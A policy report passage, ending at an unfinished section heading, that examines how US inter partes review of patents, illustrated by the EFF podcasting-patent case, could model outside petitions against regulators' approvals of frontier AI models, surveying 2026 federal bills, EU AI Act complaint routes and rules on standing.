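# Inter partes review as a model for outside challenges to the approval of frontier AI models

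## What an approval of a frontier model is, and why an outsider might contest it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. An approval is a regulator's decision to let the developer train, use or release such a model, with or without conditions. To decide well, the regulator needs to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Most of the evidence comes from the developer, which ran most of the tests and has a lot of money at stake. The regulator will therefore sometimes approve a model that it should have refused. Neither side has much reason to look for the error afterwards, because the developer has its approval and the regulator has other applications to review.

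The US Patent and Trademark Office faces a similar difficulty. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. They work with the applicant, in limited time, and rarely hear from the competitors whom the patent will shut out of a market. Some bad patents get through, so US law lets outsiders challenge a patent after the office has granted it. In an inter partes review (IPR), someone other than the owner asks a tribunal inside the office, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, to cancel claims of the patent. The challenger faces a lower standard of proof than in court. Competitors have a commercial reason to search for whatever the examiner missed.

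Could an outsider file a petition like those in inter partes review (IPR) against the approval of a frontier model, and what would happen to approvals if the petitioner had little to prove? IPR is settled law, but approval of AI models in the United States is a mixture of informal practice and bills that Congress has not passed. No known bill or paper fully describes an IPR-style petition against a model's approval, so most of what anyone can say about its design is inferred from related systems.

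Outsiders sometimes find what a product's maker missed. In 1937 the control laboratory of an American drug firm, S. E. Massengill, cleared a liquid strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, the American Medical Association's laboratory became the first to test the medicine for toxicity and found a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses the story to argue for regulators, since no US agency at the time required proof that a new drug was safe. The story supports outside scrutiny equally well, because the people who found the poison had no stake in the product.

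A rough form of outside challenge to an AI model has already happened. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, a company other than the developer found a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the government restricted the model. The company got a hearing because it could reach the right officials, and a university researcher with the same evidence might not have got one.

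### How approval regulation would work

Under approval regulation, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it to be safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates new types of aircraft this way, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does medicines. Proposals to do the same for AI include a 2023 framework, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office and written with Senator Josh Hawley, under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

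Salvador's schematic is an early and unusually detailed attempt to write down the procedure. No government has adopted it. Salvador borrows most of its parts from the FAA's aircraft certification and imagines a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, running it.

The process starts with a number. A developer reports how much computing power it plans to use in training, and as a rule only models above 10²⁶ operations go any further. Before training begins, the developer files an application that covers:

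- the model's full design and planned uses
- the training timetable
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points along the way
- the safety measures that match those predictions
- the security of the data centres

A certification board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials checks all this, scrutinising the predictions most closely, and authorises the training run. A developer that underestimates its model risks a pause when the model turns out stronger than predicted, and one that overestimates it pays for precautions it did not need. Salvador hopes this will give developers a reason to forecast honestly.

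While the model trains, the agency takes the lead in setting the requirements, which Salvador calls the certification basis, and the developer takes the lead in planning experiments to show that the model meets them. After training, the developer runs the experiments and writes up the results. Where a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the write-up becomes something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Agency staff watch some of the tests, repeat a sample of them, and have full access to the model so they can run their own.

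The board then decides. If it approves the model, the developer receives a deployment card listing the conditions under which it may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. After release, the agency and the developer test the model again as new techniques appear, the developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The agency can suspend or revoke the approval, or fine the developer.

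Mistakes can enter at nearly every step of an approval, and Salvador acknowledges most of them. One aviation rule requires the power supply for emergency lights to keep them bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has an equally checkable rule to ensure that a model won't help a stranger make a pathogen, so a list of requirements can be precise and still leave out the danger that matters. Salvador describes this as an illusion of safety. A developer may also report its results dishonestly, or give the agency a different model from the one it releases. An approval can also become outdated, because new software built around a model can make it more capable than it was when tested.

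Different outsiders could know about each of these failures. A security researcher might have a working jailbreak. A rival laboratory that has trained a similar model might know that a standard test understates what such models can do. A former employee might know that the company never ran one of the experiments it reported. Salvador's process lets independent experts sit on the board and lets the public comment on general requirements, and Salvador recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. But outsiders cannot contest the approval of a particular model in any of the five phases.

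### Where approval stands in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to obtain approval for a frontier model. Developers can volunteer their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI that led to a "voluntary framework" for testing before release. According to one of its clauses, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

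The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that a series of separate steps now amounts to a licence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it. These events don't prove that a developer must ask permission, since OpenAI agreed to the request and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen export controls put on a competitor's models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think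 tank that shares few of the Center's political views, also describes the arrangement as a disguised licensing system.

An approval of this sort gives a challenger almost no basis for an argument, because both the standard and the reasons are secret. Cato calls the process "essentially undisputable", mainly with the developer in mind. An outsider who thinks the government cleared a model too readily is in an even weaker position than the developer, who at least took part in the talks.

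Some of the pressure for a formal power comes from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to reverse a deployment matters for outside challenges because a successful petition would achieve little if the regulator could not undo its approval.

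The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the longest public history. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license private assessors, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

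Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay an independent auditor each year to check that it follows that framework. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor, must also examine whether that developer's framework and conduct are good enough. The IVO should therefore not approve a poor framework, even if the company follows it faithfully enough to pass the audit.

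A model passes as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model passes, because the answer depends on forecasts of rare events and hoped-for benefits, and a challenger would often be disputing those forecasts.

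The July bill does not provide for the approval of models. As Sexton points out, nobody has to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce can then issue an emergency order. The nearest thing to an approval is the licence that the Under Secretary grants to an IVO. An outsider could in principle challenge that licence, but this would be an indirect way to contest a single model.

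A compulsory test is not an approval either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but gives it no power to stop one. A developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline for finishing its evaluation. According to the institute, how much this requirement constrains developers depends on CAISI's capacity. Sexton puts the agency's budget at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year.

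By early December 2026 three federal bills were in play, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the checking and in what the government has to decide:

| Bill | Who checks the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
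| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | IVOs | Whether to approve each advanced model; no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | IVOs | Whether to block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Whether a model meets federal safety standards, and whether to block its release |

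The MONITOR Act offers the clearest target for someone who wants to contest a release. When a law requires approval, an official has to issue one, presumably with a date and a supporting file, and a petitioner can ask a tribunal to set it aside. If the law only allows the government to block a model, the model is released unless the government acts, so the petitioner has to challenge an official's failure to act.

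None of the three had become law by 4 December. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The House had therefore not voted on the FRONTIER Act by then. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, who led the original, is not formally on the new version, though Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

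The revision also changed the approach to state laws. In the July announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter praised the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. They announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

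Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether approval is a good idea

Sexton, writing for the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting. The United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and the most powerful AI models can do comparable harm. A voluntary scheme fails because a laboratory can withdraw at any time. It also leaves the White House to improvise, so a developer's fortunes may depend on its relations with whoever is in office. Sexton grants that under a formal scheme, agencies can take years over decisions that developers make in months, a future administration could abuse its power over releases, and IVOs might approve models without real scrutiny because the laboratories they audit also pay them.

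Cato opposes approval because it expects a vetting agency to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, punish firms that are out of political favour, and leave everyone unsure of the law. It argues that the danger of retaliation is especially high because AI produces speech, and a government that controls the release of a model has leverage over what the model will say. Yet Cato concedes that a process set up by Congress would be better than the present one in some respects, because officials would have to publish their reasoning, and industry and scientists could criticise it and appeal.

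A petition route would address only some of these worries. It would deal fairly directly with a regulator that has grown too close to the industry, because people the industry does not pay could force a second look. It would help much less when the government refuses a company approval out of spite, because that company needs its own appeal. It could also make politicised decisions more common if rivals learned to file petitions against whichever developer was out of favour. Sexton's list of requirements leaves room for some kind of review. Sexton argues that decisions to block or release a model should be time-limited and as reversible as possible, because a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

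The dispute over whether to require approvals at all will not be settled soon, but a way to challenge them can be designed without settling it. From here on, this report assumes that a US regulator approves frontier models through a procedure similar to Salvador's, and that an outsider believes one of its approvals is wrong.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Under the preponderance of the evidence standard, a party must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which US courts require before they hold a patent invalid. If a tribunal saw a 60 per cent chance that a model breached a safety requirement, the challenger would win on a preponderance,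 but would most likely lose if it needed clear and convincing evidence. The burden can also shift from one party to another. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO can demonstrate that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

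## How inter partes review runs, from petition to appeal

Congress created inter partes review in the America Invents Act of 2011. It believed that the Patent Office was granting too many doubtful patents, and that getting rid of one took too long and cost too much.

A patent gives its owner the sole right to make, use or sell an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. Its numbered claims define that right, and a challenger attacks them one by one. Among other things, the invention must be new and must not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners judge both against the prior art, which is what the public already knew when the inventor applied.

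### Why Congress wanted a new procedure

A court could always hold a bad patent invalid, but a patent suit typically takes several years and costs more than a million dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board and Inter Partes Review* (2024). And a court will usually consider whether a patent is valid only if the owner has sued or threatened to sue the challenger. Members of Congress also worried about so-called patent trolls, firms that make and sell nothing and earn their money by enforcing patents. A troll can demand much less than a trial would cost, and many businesses will pay even if they think the patent is bad.

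Before inter partes review, the Patent Office had two procedures for reconsidering a patent it had granted, and neither helped challengers much. In ex parte reexamination, which still exists, anyone can ask the office at any time to reconsider a patent because an older patent or publication raises a "substantial new question" about it. If the office agrees, the challenger takes no further part, and the examiner and the patent owner work through the question between themselves, as they did in the original examination.

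Inter partes reexamination, which Congress added in 1999, let the challenger stay in the proceeding and submit comments and declarations. In exchange, the challenger could not later raise any ground of invalidity that it could have raised before the patent office. Until 2002, it also could not appeal to a court if it lost. A company expecting a lawsuit therefore had to give up a lot for a small role in the reexamination.

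The 2011 act replaced inter partes reexamination with inter partes review, which is closer to a trial. The challenger became a full party, with its own experts, a chance to question the patent owner's experts, and a right to an oral hearing. Three of the Board's administrative patent judges decide the case instead of an examiner. The Board has more than 200 of these judges, and the law requires them to have "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability".

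### What a challenger may argue

Section 311 of the U.S. Code's *Inter Partes Review* (2012) allows an IPR petitioner to argue only that a claim lacks novelty or was obvious, using only patents and printed publications as prior art. A petitioner cannot argue that the patent covers an abstract idea, that its wording is too vague, or that nobody could build the invention from the description. A petitioner also cannot prove that the invention was old by showing that a shop sold it or that engineers used it in public, although either fact could invalidate the patent in court.

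Limiting challenges to earlier patents and printed publications keeps cases small. The judges can compare a claim with a dated article element by element, mostly on paper, without having to decide whose memory of decades-old events is accurate.

Post-grant review, which the same act created, allows challenges on much wider grounds. A petitioner may raise any of the legal requirements for a valid patent and use any kind of prior art, but must file within nine months of the grant. An IPR petitioner has to wait until those nine months are over and any post-grant review has ended. The threshold for opening a post-grant review is also higher. The petitioner must show that at least one claim is more likely than not unpatentable, or raise a new legal question that matters to other patents. An IPR petitioner needs to show only a "reasonable likelihood" of success on one claim.

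| | Federal court | Inter partes review | Post-grant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge | Usually only someone the owner has sued or threatened | Anyone except the owner | Anyone except the owner |
| When | Once there is a dispute | After the first nine months | Within the first nine months |
| Grounds | Any requirement for a valid patent | Novelty and obviousness | Any requirement for a valid patent |
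| Prior art | Any kind | Patents and printed publications | Any kind |
| Opening threshold | No comparable step | Reasonable likelihood of success on one claim | One claim more likely than not unpatentable |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance of the evidence | Preponderance of the evidence |

Post-grant review has the same one-year deadline as IPR, so the Board may not need to limit the grounds for a challenge in order to decide quickly. But it received only 30 post-grant petitions in fiscal year 2023, compared with 1,209 for IPR, and nobody knows how well it would meet the deadline if a thousand petitioners a year could raise every kind of objection.

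### The petition

A challenge to the so-called podcasting patent went through every stage of an IPR. In January 2013 a Texas company called Personal Audio began suing podcasters, including the comedian Adam Carolla, and it soon also sued three television networks. Personal Audio did no podcasting itself, but it owned US patent 8,112,504, which the office had issued on 7 February 2012 and which traced back to an application from October 1996.

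Post-grant review was never available for this patent, because it covers only patents filed under the 2011 act's new rules. Even if it had been, the nine-month window for requesting it would have closed in November 2012, two months before the first lawsuits. This timing suggests that so few people use post-grant review because those who will care about a patent often don't know it exists until the owner's lawyers write to them.

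The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, was not a defendant in any of the lawsuits, so a court would probably have turned it away, but anyone except the patent's owner can file for IPR. In May 2013 EFF asked the public for money and for examples of early podcasting. It met its original goal of $30,000 in under ten hours, according to Williams (2013), and by October it had $76,160. EFF said the money would go mainly on Patent Office filing fees, since its lawyers were working for free. It filed the petition on 16 October, according to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2013), which helped to write it. EFF filed a revised version two weeks later.

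Under section 312, a petitioner must pay the fee and name everyone with a real interest in the case. It must also identify each claim it is challenging, the grounds, and the evidence for each ground. The petition must include copies of the patents and publications it relies on and a sworn declaration from any expert. The patent owner gets a copy, and the patent office publishes the petition. The petitioner therefore has to set out most of its case in the petition, so the judges can assess it when they decide whether to proceed.

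EFF challenged five claims. The main one described a system that stores the episodes of a series on a server and keeps an up-to-date file at a fixed web address, which lists each episode with a description and a link. EFF gave five grounds for arguing that other people had done this first.

### The decision to open a review

The patent owner may respond to the petition within three months. The Director of the Patent Office then has three months to decide whether to institute a review. For most of IPR's history, the Director left this decision to the three judges who would hear the case, but took it back in 2025, according to a letter of protest from 22 law professors and the consumer group Public Citizen (2025).

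Personal Audio filed its preliminary response on 7 February 2014. On 18 April the panel opened a review of all five claims, but on only two of the five grounds. The panel's reasons in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Personal Audio, LLC* (Anderson, 2014) show how strictly the Board can apply the rule about printed publications.

Three of EFF's grounds relied on "Geek of the Week", an internet talk show that Carl Malamud started in 1993. EFF had a copy of a web page about the show and a message in which Marc Andreessen, who wrote an early web browser, gave the page's address. But EFF could not show that an interested reader making a reasonable effort would have found the message, so the panel would not treat the page as a publication. Another document was a private email. Some dated news articles about the show counted as publications, but EFF had not shown where they described each part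 of the claims. Malamud gave a sworn account of what he had done, but the panel used it only to identify documents, because testimony about earlier public use falls outside IPR.

So the man who had put a talk show on the internet three years before Personal Audio's earliest application could not use his own story to defeat the patent. In court his account would have been admissible evidence of earlier public use. The two grounds that survived both rested on documents with clear dates:

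- a 1996 article in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, about an experiment in which the broadcaster CBC put radio programmes on a server
- a 1995 thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a system for distributing CNN news video online

The Director may refuse to open a review even when a petition meets the threshold, and section 314 makes the decision final either way. In *Cuozzo* (2016) the Supreme Court held that a patent owner could not overturn a review by arguing that the petition had been too vague, though it left room for appeals on constitutional questions or where the office acts outside its powers. In *Thryv* (2020) it applied the same rule to the one-year deadline for petitions from companies the owner has sued, so the owner cannot appeal if the office gets the date wrong. The Court reasoned that such appeals would revive bad patents for reasons unrelated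 to their merits. The drawback is that whoever decides whether to open a review has a great deal of power and little supervision.

*SAS* (2018) limited that power in one respect. The Board used to review only the claims that looked weak. The Court held that if the Board opens a review, it must rule on every claim the petitioner challenged. The office has since applied the same approach to grounds, so EFF's panel would now have to review all five grounds or none.

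### From institution to hearing

Once a review is open, the owner files a full response and the petitioner replies. Each side relies heavily on written declarations from experts, whom the other side may question under oath. Parties must also hand over the exhibits they cite and any unprivileged information that contradicts their own position. To obtain anything more, a party needs the other side's agreement or an order from the Board that it is necessary "in the interest of justice". The Board considers whether there is more than a mere possibility of finding something useful, whether the party could get it some other way, and how burdensome the request would be.

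These limits did not harm EFF, because the article and the thesis were public. A person contesting the approval of a frontier model would often need test results that only the developer and the regulator have, so the same limits could defeat the challenge.

The questioning of experts made a difference in the podcasting case, where much of the dispute was about the word "episode". The CNN system split each day's programme into separate news stories and listed them on a contents page. In its *Patent Owner's Response Under 37 C.F.R. § 42.120* (2014) and at the hearing, Personal Audio argued that an episode had to be a whole programme, in which case the contents page listed only one. EFF said that a single news story could be an episode. When EFF's lawyers questioned Personal Audio's expert, he accepted that the thesis did show episodes under the panel's provisional definition of the word.

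A patent owner who expects to lose can ask to replace a claim with a narrower one. The office made this easier with a pilot programme in 2019, and the share of decisions that allowed at least one substitute claim rose from 14 to 24 per cent. Personal Audio defended its original claims.

The parties can also settle. If they jointly ask to end the review before the Board has decided the merits, it ends for that petitioner, who can still raise the same arguments elsewhere. If no petitioner remains, the Board can either end the review or continue it. About 30 per cent of the IPR and post-grant petitions resolved in the 2023 fiscal year ended in settlement.

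Letting a challenger settle and withdraw makes sense in a commercial dispute, but would be an awkward rule to copy for AI safety. A rival laboratory that had found a dangerous flaw in a model could agree to drop its petition in return for money or a licence, leaving the flaw in place. The tribunal would need to use its power to continue the review after a settlement, or the law would have to require it to.

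The panel heard the podcasting case on 17 December 2014. Hearings typically last about an hour for each side and consist almost entirely of lawyers' arguments. The Board can hear witnesses in person but seldom does.

### The decision and the appeals

The Board must issue its final decision within a year of opening the review, or within 18 months if there is good cause. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Personal Audio, LLC* (Anderson, 2015), the panel issued its decision on 10 April 2015, eight days before the one-year deadline, and found all five claims unpatentable on both grounds.

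The Board adopted EFF's meaning of "episode", partly because Personal Audio's own patent described a programme segment as something that could be an episode in a series. At the time, the Board gave each term in a claim its broadest reasonable meaning. This favours challengers, because a broad claim is more likely to cover something that already existed. In *Cuozzo*, the Supreme Court upheld the office's right to use that approach, but the office switched to the courts' approach in November 2018.

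Personal Audio also argued that the CNN system did not update its list, because it made a new page at a new address every day. The panel replied that nothing in the claim ruled this out. It also agreed with EFF's expert that, even if the claim required a single page at a fixed address, using one would have been a "trivial modification".

The decision also shows part of what went wrong in the original examination. The examiner had allowed the patent because they found nothing in the prior art that suggested an updated file listing episodes and their web addresses. The CNN thesis described something very close to that, and the panel found no sign that the examiner had considered it. EFF had found the thesis after a public request for help, which reached many more people than an examiner could have consulted.

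Personal Audio asked for a rehearing, which the panel refused in July 2015, and then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all patent appeals. Since 2021, a losing party can also ask the Director to review the decision. Anyone can file a petition with the Board, but a party can bring a case to federal court only if it has a concrete stake in the outcome. In 2014, the Federal Circuit had refused to hear an appeal by another non-profit, Consumer Watchdog. Newman (2017), in *Personal Audio, LLC v. Electronic Frontier Foundation*, held that EFF could take part because the patent owner had brought the appeal and EFF was defending the Board's decision. If EFF had lost before the Board, it probably could not have appealed. A public-interest group that challenged the approval of an AI model could likewise be unable to appeal a loss, even though the developer could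 appeal if the group won.

The Federal Circuit upheld the Board on 7 August 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 14 May 2018. Under section 318, the office has to wait until the appeals are over before it can cancel claims. It cancelled these in July 2018, more than three years after the Board had ruled against them and almost five years after EFF filed.

Delays like these are tolerable for a patent that lasts 20 years, but a frontier model may be out of date before the Board reaches its first decision. In EFF's case, that decision came 18 months after the original petition.

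### What a review costs

EFF's $76,160 is a poor guide to the normal price because its lawyers worked for free. A 2019 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the median cost of litigating an IPR was between $100,000 and $350,000, depending on the technology and the amount at stake. The median for a patent suit in court ranged from $700,000 to $8 million. The professors who signed the letter with Public Citizen estimate that an IPR costs roughly a fifth as much as a trial.

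That cost is small for a company facing a claim for millions but large for an individual podcaster, and Personal Audio had sued several. EFF could raise the money because more than a thousand people donated and because a win would help anyone Personal Audio might sue next. A lone security researcher with evidence against a model's approval would need a similar backer or a much cheaper procedure.

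### Two standards of proof

In September 2014, while EFF's petition was pending, a Texas jury found that the television network CBS had infringed the same patent and awarded Personal Audio $1.3 million. The jury also rejected CBS's argument that the patent was invalid. Seven months later the Board reached the opposite conclusion about the same claims. The trial court waited for the appeals in EFF's case to end, both sides accepted that the result bound them, and the court entered judgment for CBS (Midha, *The Procedural Pathway Matters*, 2020). The trade site IPWatchdog complained in *Federal Circuit upholds PTAB invalidation of podcasting patent* (2017) that a single petition by "patent nihilists" had been enough to undo the jury's work.

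CBS had to prove its point by clear and convincing evidence, while EFF needed only a preponderance. That difference may help explain why CBS lost and EFF won. But CBS later told the Supreme Court that the Board had relied on information the jury did not have, and if that is right, the difference in standards can't be the whole explanation.

The higher standard in court comes from the Patent Act, which requires judges to presume that a patent is valid. In June 2011, three months before the America Invents Act became law, the Supreme Court held in *Microsoft v. i4i* that a challenger must overcome this presumption with clear and convincing evidence. The usual justification is that experts at the Patent Office have already examined the invention, and a jury with no technical training should hesitate to overrule them. Microsoft argued that this made no sense when the office had never seen the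 evidence. The Court kept the same standard for all evidence but said that a jury could give more weight to evidence the office had not considered.

In section 316, Congress chose the lower standard for IPR and placed the burden on the petitioner. The argument for deferring to experts is much weaker here, because the Board belongs to the same office and has its own technically trained judges. Anderson acknowledged the examiner's reasons for allowing the podcasting patent but said that they did not bind the panel. In *Cuozzo* the Supreme Court described IPR as "more like a specialized agency proceeding" than a lawsuit, and said that it serves the public purpose of keeping patents within their proper limits. The Court recognised that a court and the Board might disagree about the same patent, and treated this as a consequence of the system Congress designed.

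Many patent owners consider inter partes review unfair because they have to persuade the patent office a second time, when they may already have raised money or built a business on the patent. In *Oil States* (2018), an owner argued that only a court, with a jury, could take away a patent. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a patent is a public franchise, which the government grants on the understanding that the office may reconsider it, and that Congress can leave that reconsideration to an agency. Permission to release a frontier model looks even more like a conditional government grant, so a developer would probably have trouble winning with the same argument.

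## Deciding who may file, and how often

Anyone except a patent's owner may ask for inter partes review, so EFF could challenge the podcasting patent even though Personal Audio had never sued it. A law on AI approvals could copy that rule, or it could allow challenges only from people injured by the approval or only from the kinds of petitioner it names. Its drafters must also decide how many challenges to allow against a single approval.

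### Anyone, the injured, or a named class

Europe's rule is especially generous. Under the European Patent Convention, any person may oppose a patent within nine months of its grant. The opponent pays a fee of less than €1,000 and does not have to explain its interest in the case. In a 1999 decision, G 3/97, the highest tribunal of the European Patent Office held that an opponent may even act as a front for someone else, unless the arrangement is an abuse, for example because the patent's owner is behind it. If the opponent withdraws, the office may continue the case on its own.

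The argument for letting anyone file is that the public benefits when a bad patent is cancelled, no matter who finds the fault. The same is true of a bad approval, and nobody can predict who will find the evidence against a model.

A petition route for AI approvals might attract too few petitions, rather than the flood that critics usually worry about. The Federal Register's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), the US Patent Office's proposal for new limits on IPR, cites research from 2016 on who files. In more than 80 per cent of reviews, the petitioner was also fighting the patent in court. Most petitioners are therefore companies defending themselves, and EFF was unusual. Nobody gets sued for infringing a model's approval, so the AI route would lack the main source of patent petitions. It would depend on people who profit from a developer's troubles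 and on non-profits that can raise the money.

Requiring petitioners to show an injury would work badly for catastrophic risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon threatens everybody about equally, so nobody could show an injury of their own before an accident, and a petition filed afterward would be too late to prevent it. The requirement might suit ordinary product faults, and it would ensure that every petitioner had a stake in the case and a reason to argue it well.

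A law could instead list the groups it trusts to file:

| Petitioner | What it could contribute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited researchers | Technical skill without a commercial stake | Someone has to accredit them, and a regulator could leave out its critics |
| Rival laboratories | Money, and experience of training similar models | They gain if a petition delays a competitor |
| Deployers, which build products on the model | Records of how it fails in daily use | They need the developer's goodwill to keep their access |
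| State attorneys general | Lawyers, investigators and a duty to the public | Most hold elected office and could file for political reasons |

A former employee who knows that the developer skipped a safety test fits none of the listed groups. Letting anyone file would avoid excluding such a person, and the listed groups could still get lower fees or a guaranteed answer.

### Standing before an agency and before a court

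Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The rule comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot waive it.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how hard it is for an outsider to meet that test after a safety regulator has approved a product. Four medical associations and several doctors who oppose abortion sued the FDA for relaxing its conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications. The Supreme Court unanimously found this too speculative, and noted that federal law already let doctors refuse to provide treatment that violated their conscience. It added that the plaintiffs would lack standing even if nobody else could sue. A safety charity that sued over an approved AI model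 would face a similar objection.

Congress can choose who may bring a challenge before an agency, because an agency is not a court. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to change a decision. One of the associations in the mifepristone case filed one in 2002, and the FDA did not reject it until 2016. A right to petition is of little use without a deadline for the answer, which IPR has and citizen petitions of that kind did not.

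The constitutional rule applies again when a petitioner loses and wants to appeal. In 2006 Consumer Watchdog asked the patent office to reexamine the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation's patent on human embryonic stem cells. It used the older inter partes reexamination and lost before the Board. The statute gave it a right to appeal, but in *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), the Federal Circuit dismissed the case because losing before the agency did not count as an injury and the group neither worked with stem cells nor planned to.

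Under a petition route for AI, developers could appeal their losses but non-profits usually could not, so the courts would hear mostly developers' complaints. Over time, the tribunal would learn to avoid only the mistakes that hurt developers. A rival laboratory would probably find it easier to appeal than a non-profit would, since courts often accept that a company is injured when the government improperly lets a competitor into its market. An appeal to the head of the agency, like the Director's review of Board decisions, would give non-profits at least a second hearing.

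### The partial routes that exist for AI

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so outsiders have no approval to contest. But it lets two groups prompt an investigation by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system, can complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and why the provider thinks the developer broke them.

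Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). Implementing rules on EUR-Lex cap the panel at 60 members. "Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, but an alert only allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter and doesn't require it to. Like someone who requests an ex parte reexamination of a patent, the panel gives its reasons and has no right to argue the case afterwards.

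Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts for the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. No qualified alert or downstream complaint is publicly known.

In the United States, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the new Under Secretary. The incident need not have hurt anyone; unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model would count. This channel is the most open of the three but leads to the least, since the bill would not oblige the Under Secretary to answer a report from the public. The Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, according to the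 Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but they concern developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. The bill has not passed, so nobody has used the channel.

### Petitions filed for money

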